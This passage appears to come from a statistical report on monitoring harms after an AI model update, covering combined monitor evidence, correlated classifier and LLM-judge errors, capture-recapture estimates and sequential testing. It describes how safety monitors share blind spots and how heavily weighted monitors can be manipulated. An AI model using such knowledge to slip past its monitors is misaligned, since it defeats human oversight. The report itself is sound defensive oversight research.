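By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the use index was 19 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one series at a time. This ratio then ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level, so no single series explains the fall. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. In the other version, they left out both the news incidents and the lawsuits. That left only company disclosures, which had little data for 2023, and the incident index rose to 146 times its starting level.

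Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the index's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is supposed to, is weak because the index mixes realised harms, misuse that companies stopped and harms that plaintiffs only allege. They also note that three annual values are too few to establish a trend statistically. The number of news reports depends on public attention, and the number of lawsuits depends on the legal market. Company disclosures rise when a company invests in detection, so better protection can look like more harm. They also had to exclude one bulk removal of shared chat links by OpenAI, which would have made up more than 80% of the company's own-initiative moderation actions in 2024.

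Counting thwarted misuse inflates the number of incidents, but it makes their result conservative, as they argue, only if thwarted misuse grew faster than realised harm. If it made up the same share of incidents every year, it would have no effect on an index measured relative to 2023. The change is also much smaller in the one comparison within a single company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation series grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by only 12.5%.

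The leave-one-out results are good evidence that the fall does not depend on one source. They cannot rule out a bias common to several sources, and the number of banned accounts still does not measure injuries. Separate indices for realised harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits would be more useful to a company deciding about a release, because a rise in each would need a different response.

### Safeguards

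The company should fix its weights, or the formula for calculating them, before it sees the results. Otherwise, on day 60, a manager who wanted to continue the release could find a respectable reason to rely on A alone, which gives an estimate of 1.4, and a manager who wanted to withdraw it could find one to rely on B and C, which give 2.0. If the company later discovers a real fault in a monitor, it should change the weight, record why, and show the result with both the old and new weights.

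It should also recompute the assessment under other weights that it could reasonably have chosen:

| Weights on day 60 | A | B | C | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected counts | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| Expected counts, 30-day half-life | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| A's capture rate uncertain by 30% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| All capture rates uncertain by 50% | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
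| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.8 |

All five estimates lie between the normal rate of 1 and the doubled rate of 2. If the company had planned to pause the release at 1.3, the choice of weights would not matter, but at 1.6 it would determine whether the company paused, and whoever makes that decision needs to know this.

Weights also give people a reason to influence the monitors with the largest weights. If an insurer set premiums using an index like the one by Trout and colleagues, a developer could improve its score by banning fewer accounts. People also change their answers when they know how they will be scored. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that in a winner-take-all forecasting contest, the best strategy is to exaggerate one's private information. A firm that sells monitoring software and competes to be named the most accurate would have a similar incentive.

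Limiting the weight of any one monitor reduces the gain from manipulating it. The company can also keep one source out of the formula, such as an occasional survey of randomly chosen users, and compare it with the weighted result. If the heavily weighted monitors show improvement but the survey does not, someone may be manipulating the monitored results. Outside evaluators can help, but their incentives need checking too. Williams and Scurrell recommend rotating evaluators and protecting whistleblowers, and warn that formal audits can become rituals that produce documents without making anyone safer.

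## Testing whether the monitors are independent

The invented example multiplies the likelihood ratios from the classifier (A), user reports (B) and hospital reports (C) to get 5.7, which is valid only if the three are independent. Suppose the company learns that its complaints team forwards injury complaints to the hospitals, and that all six hospital reports began as complaints that B had already counted. C then adds no evidence beyond B. Without C, the ratio falls from 5.7 to 1.8, and the probability that the update has doubled the harm falls from 39% to 16%.

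### What independence means

Monitors don't have to be unrelated in every sense. If harm doubles, all of them should report more of it. What matters is *conditional independence*: for any given true harm rate, knowing one monitor's error does not help to predict another's. If *x* and *y* are the reports of two monitors and *r* is the true harm rate, this means

P(*x* and *y*, given *r*) = P(*x*, given *r*) × P(*y*, given *r*).

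Agreement between monitors is a poor test of independence, because accurate monitors usually agree even when their errors are independent. Suppose two classifiers with independent errors each judge 90% of conversations correctly, in a test set that is half harmful and half harmless. They will agree on 82% of the conversations, and their verdicts will have a correlation of 0.64. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) allow for this when they compare language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by subtracting the agreement that the models' accuracies would produce by chance.

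Disagreement between monitors is also weak evidence that they are independent, because two classifiers can disagree about thousands of ordinary conversations and still miss the same rare kind of harm. The company has to examine their errors on harmful and harmless cases separately.

### What shared errors cost

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harms. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%, so the second monitor catches nine tenths of what the first one misses. If the misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

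*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the miss rate of each. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of harms, and the second monitor catches less than half of what the first one misses.

Correlation also reduces the precision of a combined estimate. Suppose *n* monitors give equally precise estimates, each with variance *v*, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average is

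(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

An average of *k* independent monitors would have a variance of *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of monitors*, which is how many independent monitors would be as precise as the correlated ones:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Four monitors with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.8. The effective number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here, however many monitors the company adds.

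An average correlation can hide strong dependence between particular monitors. If two of four monitors are exact copies and the others are independent, the average correlation is only 0.17 and the formula gives an effective number of 2.7. Deleting one of the copies raises the effective number to 3, because the equal average gave the copied source twice the weight of each other source.

### How AI monitors come to share a source

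In engineering, a *common cause* is an event or shared source that makes several monitors err together. For public incident databases, the most obvious one is the news coverage they depend on. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that this dependence makes them over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. Three databases that list the same incident may all have taken it from one newspaper article, and none of them is likely to list a harm that no journalist wrote about. Their different sizes make them look more independent than they are, but a longer list drawn from the same coverage is not a separate source. When Mengesha and colleagues compared two of them, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218.

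Complaints spread in a similar way. A user may write to the company, then to a regulator, and then to a consumer group that publishes the story. Each organisation may also forward what it receives, so one injury can appear in four places.

Monitors inside a company often miss the same harm because they rely on the same logs. If the logging software drops some conversations, every classifier run on the logs will miss them. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models missed the January incident because the search skipped a set of test runs. A second classifier run on the same selection would have missed it too.

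Classifiers can also share a blind spot because developers build them from similar models. *Prefix Probing* (2025) compares widely used safety classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, which comes in three sizes built on Qwen3 models, and others built on Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Classifiers built on different models may still make the same errors. In one risk category tested in *YouthSafe* (2025), a study of harmful chatbot responses to young people, existing classifiers missed more than 53% of the unsafe responses, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 99%. A classifier trained specifically on such risks missed 4%.

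Two classifiers' miss rates don't show how often both miss the same item. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. If their misses were independent, about 17% of harmful items would be missed by both. But with those two rates, the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 34.5%, so a company that wanted to run both classifiers would have to count the items that both missed.

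Control by one company is the hardest common cause to remove. The developer may run the classifier, design the complaint form and decide what information hospitals need to link an injury to its product. If it then narrowed its definition of harm or deleted logs sooner, every count could fall at once.

### Evidence from programs and language models

The best-known test of whether people working separately make different mistakes comes from software engineering. Some safety-critical systems ran several versions of a program, written by different people, and took a majority vote. This only works well if the versions fail on different inputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss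 it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody.

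In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake in their handling of two parts of the specification.

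Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, without which the single programs averaged 173 failures. Correlated monitors can help in the same way, by protecting against a fault in just one of them, but they give little protection against a mistake in something they all depend on, such as the company's written definition of harm.

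Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had erred at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company.

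Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. When they had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain this. A classifier built on the same model family as the assistant it monitors might therefore be too lenient about the assistant's mistakes.

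More recent studies estimate how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when less than one such item would have been expected if the judges were independent. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models on similar tasks were still worth only about two independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers.

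| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

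The three frontier models come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a separate set of safety questions, their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

These figures are a good reason not to count two classifiers as two independent monitors until somebody has tested them. They don't estimate the correlation between a classifier and a hospital, which probably share fewer errors than two language models do. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective number describes the precision of an average and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

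### Testing the monitors in use

The easiest test is to trace each report back to the person who first observed the harm. The company can record that person, the document or log the report came from, the software that processed it and the organisation that could have suppressed it. If two monitors have any of these in common, they can both err for the same reason. For an incident database, this means tracing each entry to the earliest news story and counting that story once.

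The company should then match reports that describe the same harm, using details such as the date, place, product version and type of injury. In the invented example, each report doubles the likelihood ratio, so missing one duplicate among the 39 reports on day 60 would raise the ratio from 2.8 to 5.7 and the probability of doubled harm from 24% to 39%. The company also has to remove duplicates from the past data it used to calculate the expected counts, or those counts will not be comparable with the new ones.

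Matching reports of the same harm is harder across organisations. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC collection record different fields. An entry can also combine several events. Mengesha and colleagues found that the OECD's monitor sometimes counts a news story about a general pattern as an incident, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title. A missed match counts one harm twice, and a false match removes a real harm from the count, so the company should have someone check a sample for both errors.

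Even if two monitors detect harms independently, a chance cluster of harms will raise both counts. If their capture rates are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the counts have a correlation of √(*c*₁*c*₂), or 0.17 for rates of 30% and 10%. Counting each harm once also removes this dependence. The invented example avoids it by assuming that no two monitors catch the same harm.

For classifiers, the company can plant known cases and count the joint misses. Suppose two classifiers each miss 20 of 200 planted conversations. If they are independent, about 2 conversations should be missed by both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that number should be about 11. Even 6 joint misses would be suspicious, because independent classifiers would have 6 or more less than 1% of the time. The test covers only the kinds of mistake its writers thought of.

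Testing the slower monitors requires confirmed cases, which are harms that investigators established without relying on those monitors. The company records which monitors caught each case, then calculates the correlation between their misses. Some of that correlation will arise because certain harms are hard for any monitor to detect. Kohli separated out this effect by repeatedly shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.39 for the real ones, so difficulty explained little of the correlation.

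Mistakes in the confirmed answers can create a false correlation. Suppose two classifiers are independent and each errs on 6% of cases, but 2% of the confirmed answers are wrong. Both classifiers will usually appear to err on that 2%, so their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.2. When Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the reference answers at random, the correlation among the ten small-model judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, whereas a few mistakes in the reference answers could account for a large share of an accurate classifier's apparent errors.

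### Estimating harms that nobody reported

The overlap between two monitors also contains information about the harms that both missed. *Capture-recapture* is a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. If one monitor reports *n*₁ harms, another reports *n*₂, and *b* harms appear in both sets of reports, the estimated total is

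*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *b*.

In *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, French researchers applied the method to one hospital's records and to reports of side effects. They list its conditions, including a common case definition, the same period and place, correct matching of every shared case, and independent sources.

Independence is the condition harm monitors are most likely to violate, because a severe injury makes both a user complaint and a hospital stay more likely. Suppose an update has caused 1,000 harms, 200 of them severe. Users and hospitals each report half of the severe harms and a tenth of the mild ones, and their reports are independent among harms of the same severity.

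| | True number | Reported by users | Reported by hospitals | Reported by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Mild | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 800 |
| All harms together | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 58 | 559 |

Hospitals reported 58 of the 180 harms that users reported, or 32%. The formula assumes that hospitals also reported 32% of the other harms, but they reported only 18% of all harms, because the harms that users report are unusually severe. The estimate is therefore 44% too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that such positive dependence is common in public health, where it also leads to underestimates.

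Separating the harms by severity fixes the problem in this example only because severity is the sole common cause and the company recorded it. If nobody has recorded the common cause, a model can sort the cases into hidden groups with different chances of being reported. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this to allow for causes such as weather and incident severity. It estimates that the records contain 62% to 81% of the deaths, but says some dependence between the sources may remain.

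Referrals cause a similar bias. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, simulated a population of 200,000 in which two sources referred some people to a third. A model that assumed independence estimated 154,400. More complicated models do not reliably correct this bias. When Jones and colleagues analysed real records of problem drug users in England, four models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model selected the one with the highest total, which experts considered implausible. Fit could not show which total was right, because the models differed only in what they assumed about people who appeared in no record.

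Errors in matching can instead make the estimate too high, because *b* is too low when the company fails to recognise that two reports describe the same harm. In the invented example with four monitors, no harm appears twice, so the formula would divide by zero.

A range is therefore more honest than a single total. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows how limits on the dependence between two sources give limits on the total. One measure of dependence is the odds ratio, here the odds that hospitals report a harm that the user also reported, divided by the odds for a harm that the user did not report. Independence means an odds ratio of 1. In the table, 122 harms appear only in the user reports, 122 only in the hospital reports and 58 in both, so the estimated number that neither reported is

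odds ratio × 122 × 122 / 58.

If the company believes that the odds ratio is between 1 and 4, its estimate of the total ranges from 559 to about 1,330, which includes the true total of 1,000. If the company is sure only that the dependence is positive, it can treat 559 as an approximate minimum.

### Remedies and their price

If the company knows roughly how correlated its monitors are, it can account for the correlation when it combines their evidence. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes Brown's method, which adjusts Fisher's method for correlated p-values. With *K* independent p-values and no change in harm, Fisher's statistic has a mean of 2*K* and a variance of 4*K*. Correlation leaves the mean unchanged but adds twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of its terms to the variance. Brown's method compares the statistic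 with a chi-squared distribution rescaled to match this mean and variance.

On day 60, Fisher's method gave a combined p-value of 1.4% for monitors A, B and C. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of Fisher's statistic rises from 12 to about 23 and the p-value rises to about 4%. The same correlation raises the Stouffer p-value from 0.5% to 3.6%. Correcting for correlation requires a good estimate of it. A company that assumed 0.2 when the true value was 0.5 would still exaggerate the evidence.

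If the correlation is unknown, the company can average e-values, as described earlier, or use *covariance intersection* to combine estimates. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) credits this method to Uhlmann and Julier. For two estimates with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, it chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and calculates the combined variance *v* from

1/*v* = *w*/*v*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*v*₂.

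Covariance intersection does not understate the uncertainty, whatever the correlation between the estimates, provided the original variances are correct. But *State Estimation* (2026) calls it pessimistic because it cannot use any independent information in the sources. Two independent estimates with a variance of 1 each have a combined variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection gives 1, so the second monitor adds no precision.

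For a single number such as the harm rate, giving the more precise monitor all the weight always produces the smallest variance. In the invented example, the company would rely on the classifier alone and ignore B and C, which would be a serious mistake if the update had made the classifier less sensitive. The method is more useful when monitors estimate several quantities at once, for example if one measures severe harms better and another measures mild ones better.

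Reliability engineers often make a direct allowance for common causes. They assume that a fraction *β* of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects all the components. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe this as the de facto standard model, because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. For two monitors that each miss a share *m* of harms, the share that both miss is approximately

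*βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)².

If each monitor misses 10% of harms and *β* is 0.1, both miss 1.8%, almost twice the 1% expected under independence. If *β* is 0.5, both miss 5.3%.

*β* is hard to choose. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates values for oil and gas equipment from operating experience. The project reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six facilities and found higher values than many existing sources gave. The US nuclear regulator maintains a database of common-cause failures. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reports that two analysts review each event before a risk analyst and outside experts check the results, and that classifying the events still requires judgement. AI developers do not appear to have a comparable record of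 monitor failures. Until they do, a company should try several values of *β* and see whether its decision changes.

All these corrections make the stated uncertainty more accurate, but they don't add information. To add information, the company has to replace a redundant monitor with one that draws on a different source, even if the new monitor is less precise. If the company already has one monitor with a variance of 1, adding a second with the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 with the first would reduce the combined variance to 0.75. Adding an independent monitor with a variance of 3 instead would also reduce it to 0.75, if the company weighted the two correctly.

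Experiments with language models give some support for such replacements. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, replacing some of the strongest judges with weaker but less similar ones improved both the panel's accuracy and its effective number. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models in the table reached 93.3% on their own, so independence did not fully make up for the weaker judges' errors.

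For the company in the invented example, a second classifier reading the same logs would be cheap and fast, but it would miss any harm the logs don't record. Reports from poison control centres would take longer to arrive, and somebody would have to link each case to the assistant. But the reports could reveal harms missing from the logs, as long as the centres collected the cases themselves rather than getting them from the company.

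## Checking repeatedly and reading a quiet period

So far the company in the invented example has looked at its monitors once, on day 60. In practice it would look every week or every day and would want to act as soon as the reports showed a problem. Each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Why weekly checks raise so many false alarms

Suppose that every week the company compares all the reports since the release with the number it expected, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. If nothing has changed, the gap between the two numbers still wanders at random, and sooner or later it may be wide on the day of a check. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability of at least one false alarm from a two-sided 5% test, with equal amounts of new data between checks:

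| Checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

A year of weekly checks would therefore produce a false alarm about a third of the time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that the probability reaches 100% if the checks never stop. The probability rises slowly because successive checks share most of their data. If the company tested each week's reports separately, the probability of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks would be 93%.

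Repeated checks still cause too many false alarms if a probability of harm replaces the p-value. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 checks and a target false alarm rate of 2.5%. Ordinary tests gave false alarm rates of 13–15%, and so did a rule that stopped the trial once the treatment was 97.5% likely to work. The probability rule met the target only when they raised its threshold to about 99.8%. A company that plans to withdraw an update once the probability of doubled harm passes some limit should therefore simulate how often it would withdraw harmless updates.

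### Spending a fixed error budget

One remedy is to choose a total false alarm probability in advance, such as 5%, and decide how much of it to use by each check. In vaccine surveillance, the amount usually depends on how much of the total information has arrived and on a curve the researchers chose beforehand, according to *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy*.

When reports are late, a budget based on information differs from one based on the calendar. Suppose the company plans to watch the update for a year. At the normal rate, it expects 318 reports by day 365 but only 25.3 (8%) by day 60, because the slow monitors have barely started reporting. If it divides the 5% in proportion to expected reports, it can use 0.4% by day 60, compared with 0.8% if it divides it in proportion to days. The probability of 39 or more reports by day 60 at the normal rate is 0.7%, so if day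 60 were the first check, 39 reports would trigger an alarm under the calendar budget but not under the information budget. Both budgets are valid if the company chooses between them before it looks at the data, but the information budget leaves more for the months when insurance claims (D) arrive.

The guarantee holds only if the company follows the plan. If it adds a check because some complaints look worrying, or continues for a second year because the result was nearly significant, the false alarm rate can rise above 5%.

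### The maximised sequential test

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, the US monitoring project described earlier, first used a test that compares the normal rate with one higher rate chosen in advance. Davis (2013) recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that when researchers used it on a new childhood vaccine, testing for a 20% increase in risk and testing for a doubling led to opposite conclusions.

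The same thing could happen in the invented example. The 39 reports fit a 50% increase well, but they are about 2,300 times less probable if harm has tripled than if it has not risen. A company that tested only for a tripling would find strong evidence that the update was harmless.

The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this by letting the data choose the increase. His maximised sequential probability ratio test, as Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, describe it, has three steps:

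1. At each check, find the harm rate that best fits all the reports so far. If it is no higher than normal, the score is zero.
2. Otherwise, calculate how many times more probable the reports are at that rate than at the normal rate, and take the logarithm.
3. Raise an alarm if this score exceeds a threshold fixed before monitoring began.

For *x* reports when the company expected *m*, the score is

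*x* ln(*x*/*m*) − (*x* − *m*),

which is 3.2 on day 60. To set the threshold, the company simulates perhaps a million periods of monitoring in which nothing has changed, using its planned checks and the reports it expects by each one. It records the highest score in each simulation and picks the lowest threshold that at most 5% of them exceed. It cannot just use the logarithm of 20, which suits e-values, because choosing the best-fitting rate after the fact inflates the score.

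Once the threshold allows for repeated checks, there is little reason to delay them. Silva and Kulldorff compared continuous and periodic testing and concluded that surveillance systems should test whenever new data arrive.

### Accumulating e-values

The company can also start with 1 and multiply it by a new e-value (a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no excess harm) each time another day's reports are complete. If there is no excess harm, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often or how long the company checks. Jean Ville proved the underlying inequality in 1939.

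On day 60 the product is 5.7, far below the 20 needed for an alarm. If harm had doubled, the product would typically have reached 20 around day 24. But the 5.7 comes from a bet on a doubling. If the company had bet on a 50% increase from the start, its product would now be 24, and the alarm would have sounded. It can't switch bets after seeing the reports. It could have split its stake equally between the two bets at the start, but the product would then be about 15, still too low for an alarm.

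E-values allow checks at any time, but they can be less likely to detect a real effect. In simulations by Sokolova and Sokolov with 20 checks, a planned error budget detected a real effect 86% of the time and e-values 72% of the time. With continuous monitoring, e-values did better. A company with a fixed monthly review should probably use a budget, while one whose staff watch a live dashboard would do better with e-values.

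A running product is also slow to detect harm that starts late. Suppose the company has received reports at the normal rate until the expected total is 50. The running product will typically have fallen to about one five-millionth. If harm then doubles and all four monitors are working, the company needs the reports from about 47 more days of use for the running product to reach 20, compared with 8 days if it had started afresh when the harm doubled.

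Restarting the calculation regularly avoids this but weakens the guarantee. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. One method starts a new calculation every month and takes at least 20 months, on average, to raise a false alarm. In data from 2016 onwards, it signalled in April 2018 that the scores of a model left unchanged since 2015 had become less closely related to actual repayments. A product with a fixed start never reached its threshold of 20 in the same data. The two methods are not directly comparable, because the product tested for a fall below a set limit and the restarted method tested for any change.

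### When harmful cases return at a different speed

All these tests have to use only the reports that have arrived and compare their number with the number expected by then. They can still fail if reports of harmful cases arrive faster or slower than reports of harmless ones.

Suppose the company normally finds that 10% of flagged conversations are harmful, and sends 200 new ones to human reviewers. Nothing has changed, so 20 are harmful. The reviewers recognise obvious harm quickly, and after a week they have returned 18 of the 20 harmful conversations but only 81 of the 180 harmless ones. So far, 18% of the returned conversations are harmful, and a test of whether the rate exceeds 10% gives a p-value of about 1%. If harmful cases instead took longer because they needed a second opinion, the early results would hide a real increase.

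Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a solution for audits like these in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. Their method chooses the best of several services, such as chatbots, when an AI judge scores every conversation and people audit only some. The judge may be biased, so the method corrects the judge's average score using the differences between the audit results and the judge's scores. It divides each difference by the probability of requesting that audit, because it deliberately requests audits of some kinds of conversation more often than others.

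They prove that the method can use only the audits returned so far and remain valid at every check, provided that it widens the margin of error on each side by

*p* / (*a* × *n*),

where *p* is the number of audits still pending, *n* is the number of conversations scored and *a* is the lowest probability of requesting an audit. With 50 audits pending, 10,000 conversations and a lowest probability of 10%, the extra margin is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This covers the worst case, in which every pending audit completely contradicts the AI judge.

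The guarantee therefore holds even if harmful cases come back more slowly, but the company must record the correct probability for every audit at the time it requests the audit. Ao and colleagues also assume that an audit's delay is independent of its result, given what was known at the time of the request, but they need this assumption only to bound how much longer a decision will take.

In 60 trials with delayed audits, the method always chose the better of two models, usually with little extra waiting. The test was easy because one model was right almost every time and the other about 7% of the time. The delays were also random, so the trials did not include a backlog of bad results.

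The solution does not work for user complaints, because a company knows how many audit results it is waiting for but not how many complaints are still to come. The extra margin also makes the solution unsuitable for very rare harms. A margin of 0.05 is tolerable when measuring how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, but it is 50,000 times the normal harm rate in the invented example.

### Many tests at the same time

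If a company releases 12 versions a year and tests each for four kinds of harm, it runs 48 tests a year. Many of them run at the same time because D's claims take 90 days to arrive. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the company should expect up to 2.4 false alarms a year.

The company can keep the probability of any false alarm in the year at 5% by using the Bonferroni correction, which here raises the threshold for each running product from 20 to 960. The new threshold is 48 times as high, but reaching it takes only about 2.3 times as many reports because the product grows by multiplication.

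The company might instead tolerate some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends two such methods, e-BH and SAFFRON, for medical AI with many monitors running at once. Both limit the expected share of alarms that are false. E-BH ranks the e-values from highest to lowest and raises alarms for the top *k* if the *k*th e-value is at least the number of tests divided by 0.05*k*. With 48 tests, a single alarm needs an e-value of at least 960, but four alarms need only 240 each.

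SAFFRON uses the results of earlier tests to set a threshold for each new one, and can relax the threshold after a discovery. This is harder when reports are delayed, because many earlier tests are unfinished when the next begins. The cautious approach is to set the new threshold as if the unfinished tests will find nothing. Few developers of medical AI have got far enough to face this problem. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

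### What vaccine surveillance found

The Vaccine Safety Datalink shows how well sequential tests work on real medical records. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of monitoring in a population of 9.2 million. The project tracked five vaccines, with five to seven possible side effects each, and raised ten signals. One led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the other nine proved spurious.

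The real signal was almost certainly the one for seizures that Davis describes. Small children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox were twice as likely to have seizures as those who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. US authorities then recommended separate injections for the first dose in most young children.

Repeated testing does not explain the nine spurious signals. The project ran 25 to 35 comparisons, each with a 5% false alarm rate, so chance would account for one or two. Yih and colleagues also blame imprecise background rates, changes over time in how often illnesses occurred or how doctors coded them, unsuitable comparison groups and errors in medical records.

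Schuemie and colleagues measured such errors using records of swine flu vaccinations from 2009–10. They tested 93 conditions that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, and used the apparent effects to estimate the bias in their method. Comparisons with the previous year were often badly wrong, and usually made the vaccine look harmful. Comparisons of the same people at different times were much more accurate. Correcting for bias changed the results more than correcting for repeated checks did.

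An AI company could do the same with complaints that an update could not have affected, such as those about billing. If these also appear to rise by 20%, the expected counts are probably too low. More data will not fix this, because it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer. A maximised test will therefore eventually raise an alarm over even a small bias.

Some signals weaken over time. In January 2023 US health authorities announced that the Datalink had detected a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over in the three weeks after a Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 booster. No other monitoring system found an increase, and the signal weakened over eight weeks, according to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*. Part of the apparent increase may have come from an unusually low stroke rate in the later weeks used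 for comparison. A follow-up study, *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, found no increase in the first three weeks, but did find one over six weeks among people under 65 who had received the Pfizer-BioNTech booster and a flu vaccine on the same day.

Early users can also differ from later ones. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, that appeared early in the use of a shingles vaccine and did not last. The paper suggests that the first people vaccinated tend to be at higher risk and that publicity encourages reporting. Similarly, the first users of an AI update may be its heaviest users.

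Reading individual reports is sometimes a better way to find a problem than counting them. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, written from the vaccine industry's perspective, reviews the signals the European regulator identified in 2021. All of them came from individual reports that somebody thought deserved investigation. Manufacturers' comparisons of observed and expected counts produced many high ratios, but none led to a confirmed side effect. An AI company should therefore have people read complaints as well as count them, especially to find kinds of harm it did not think to test for.

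### Finding groups that suffer more harm

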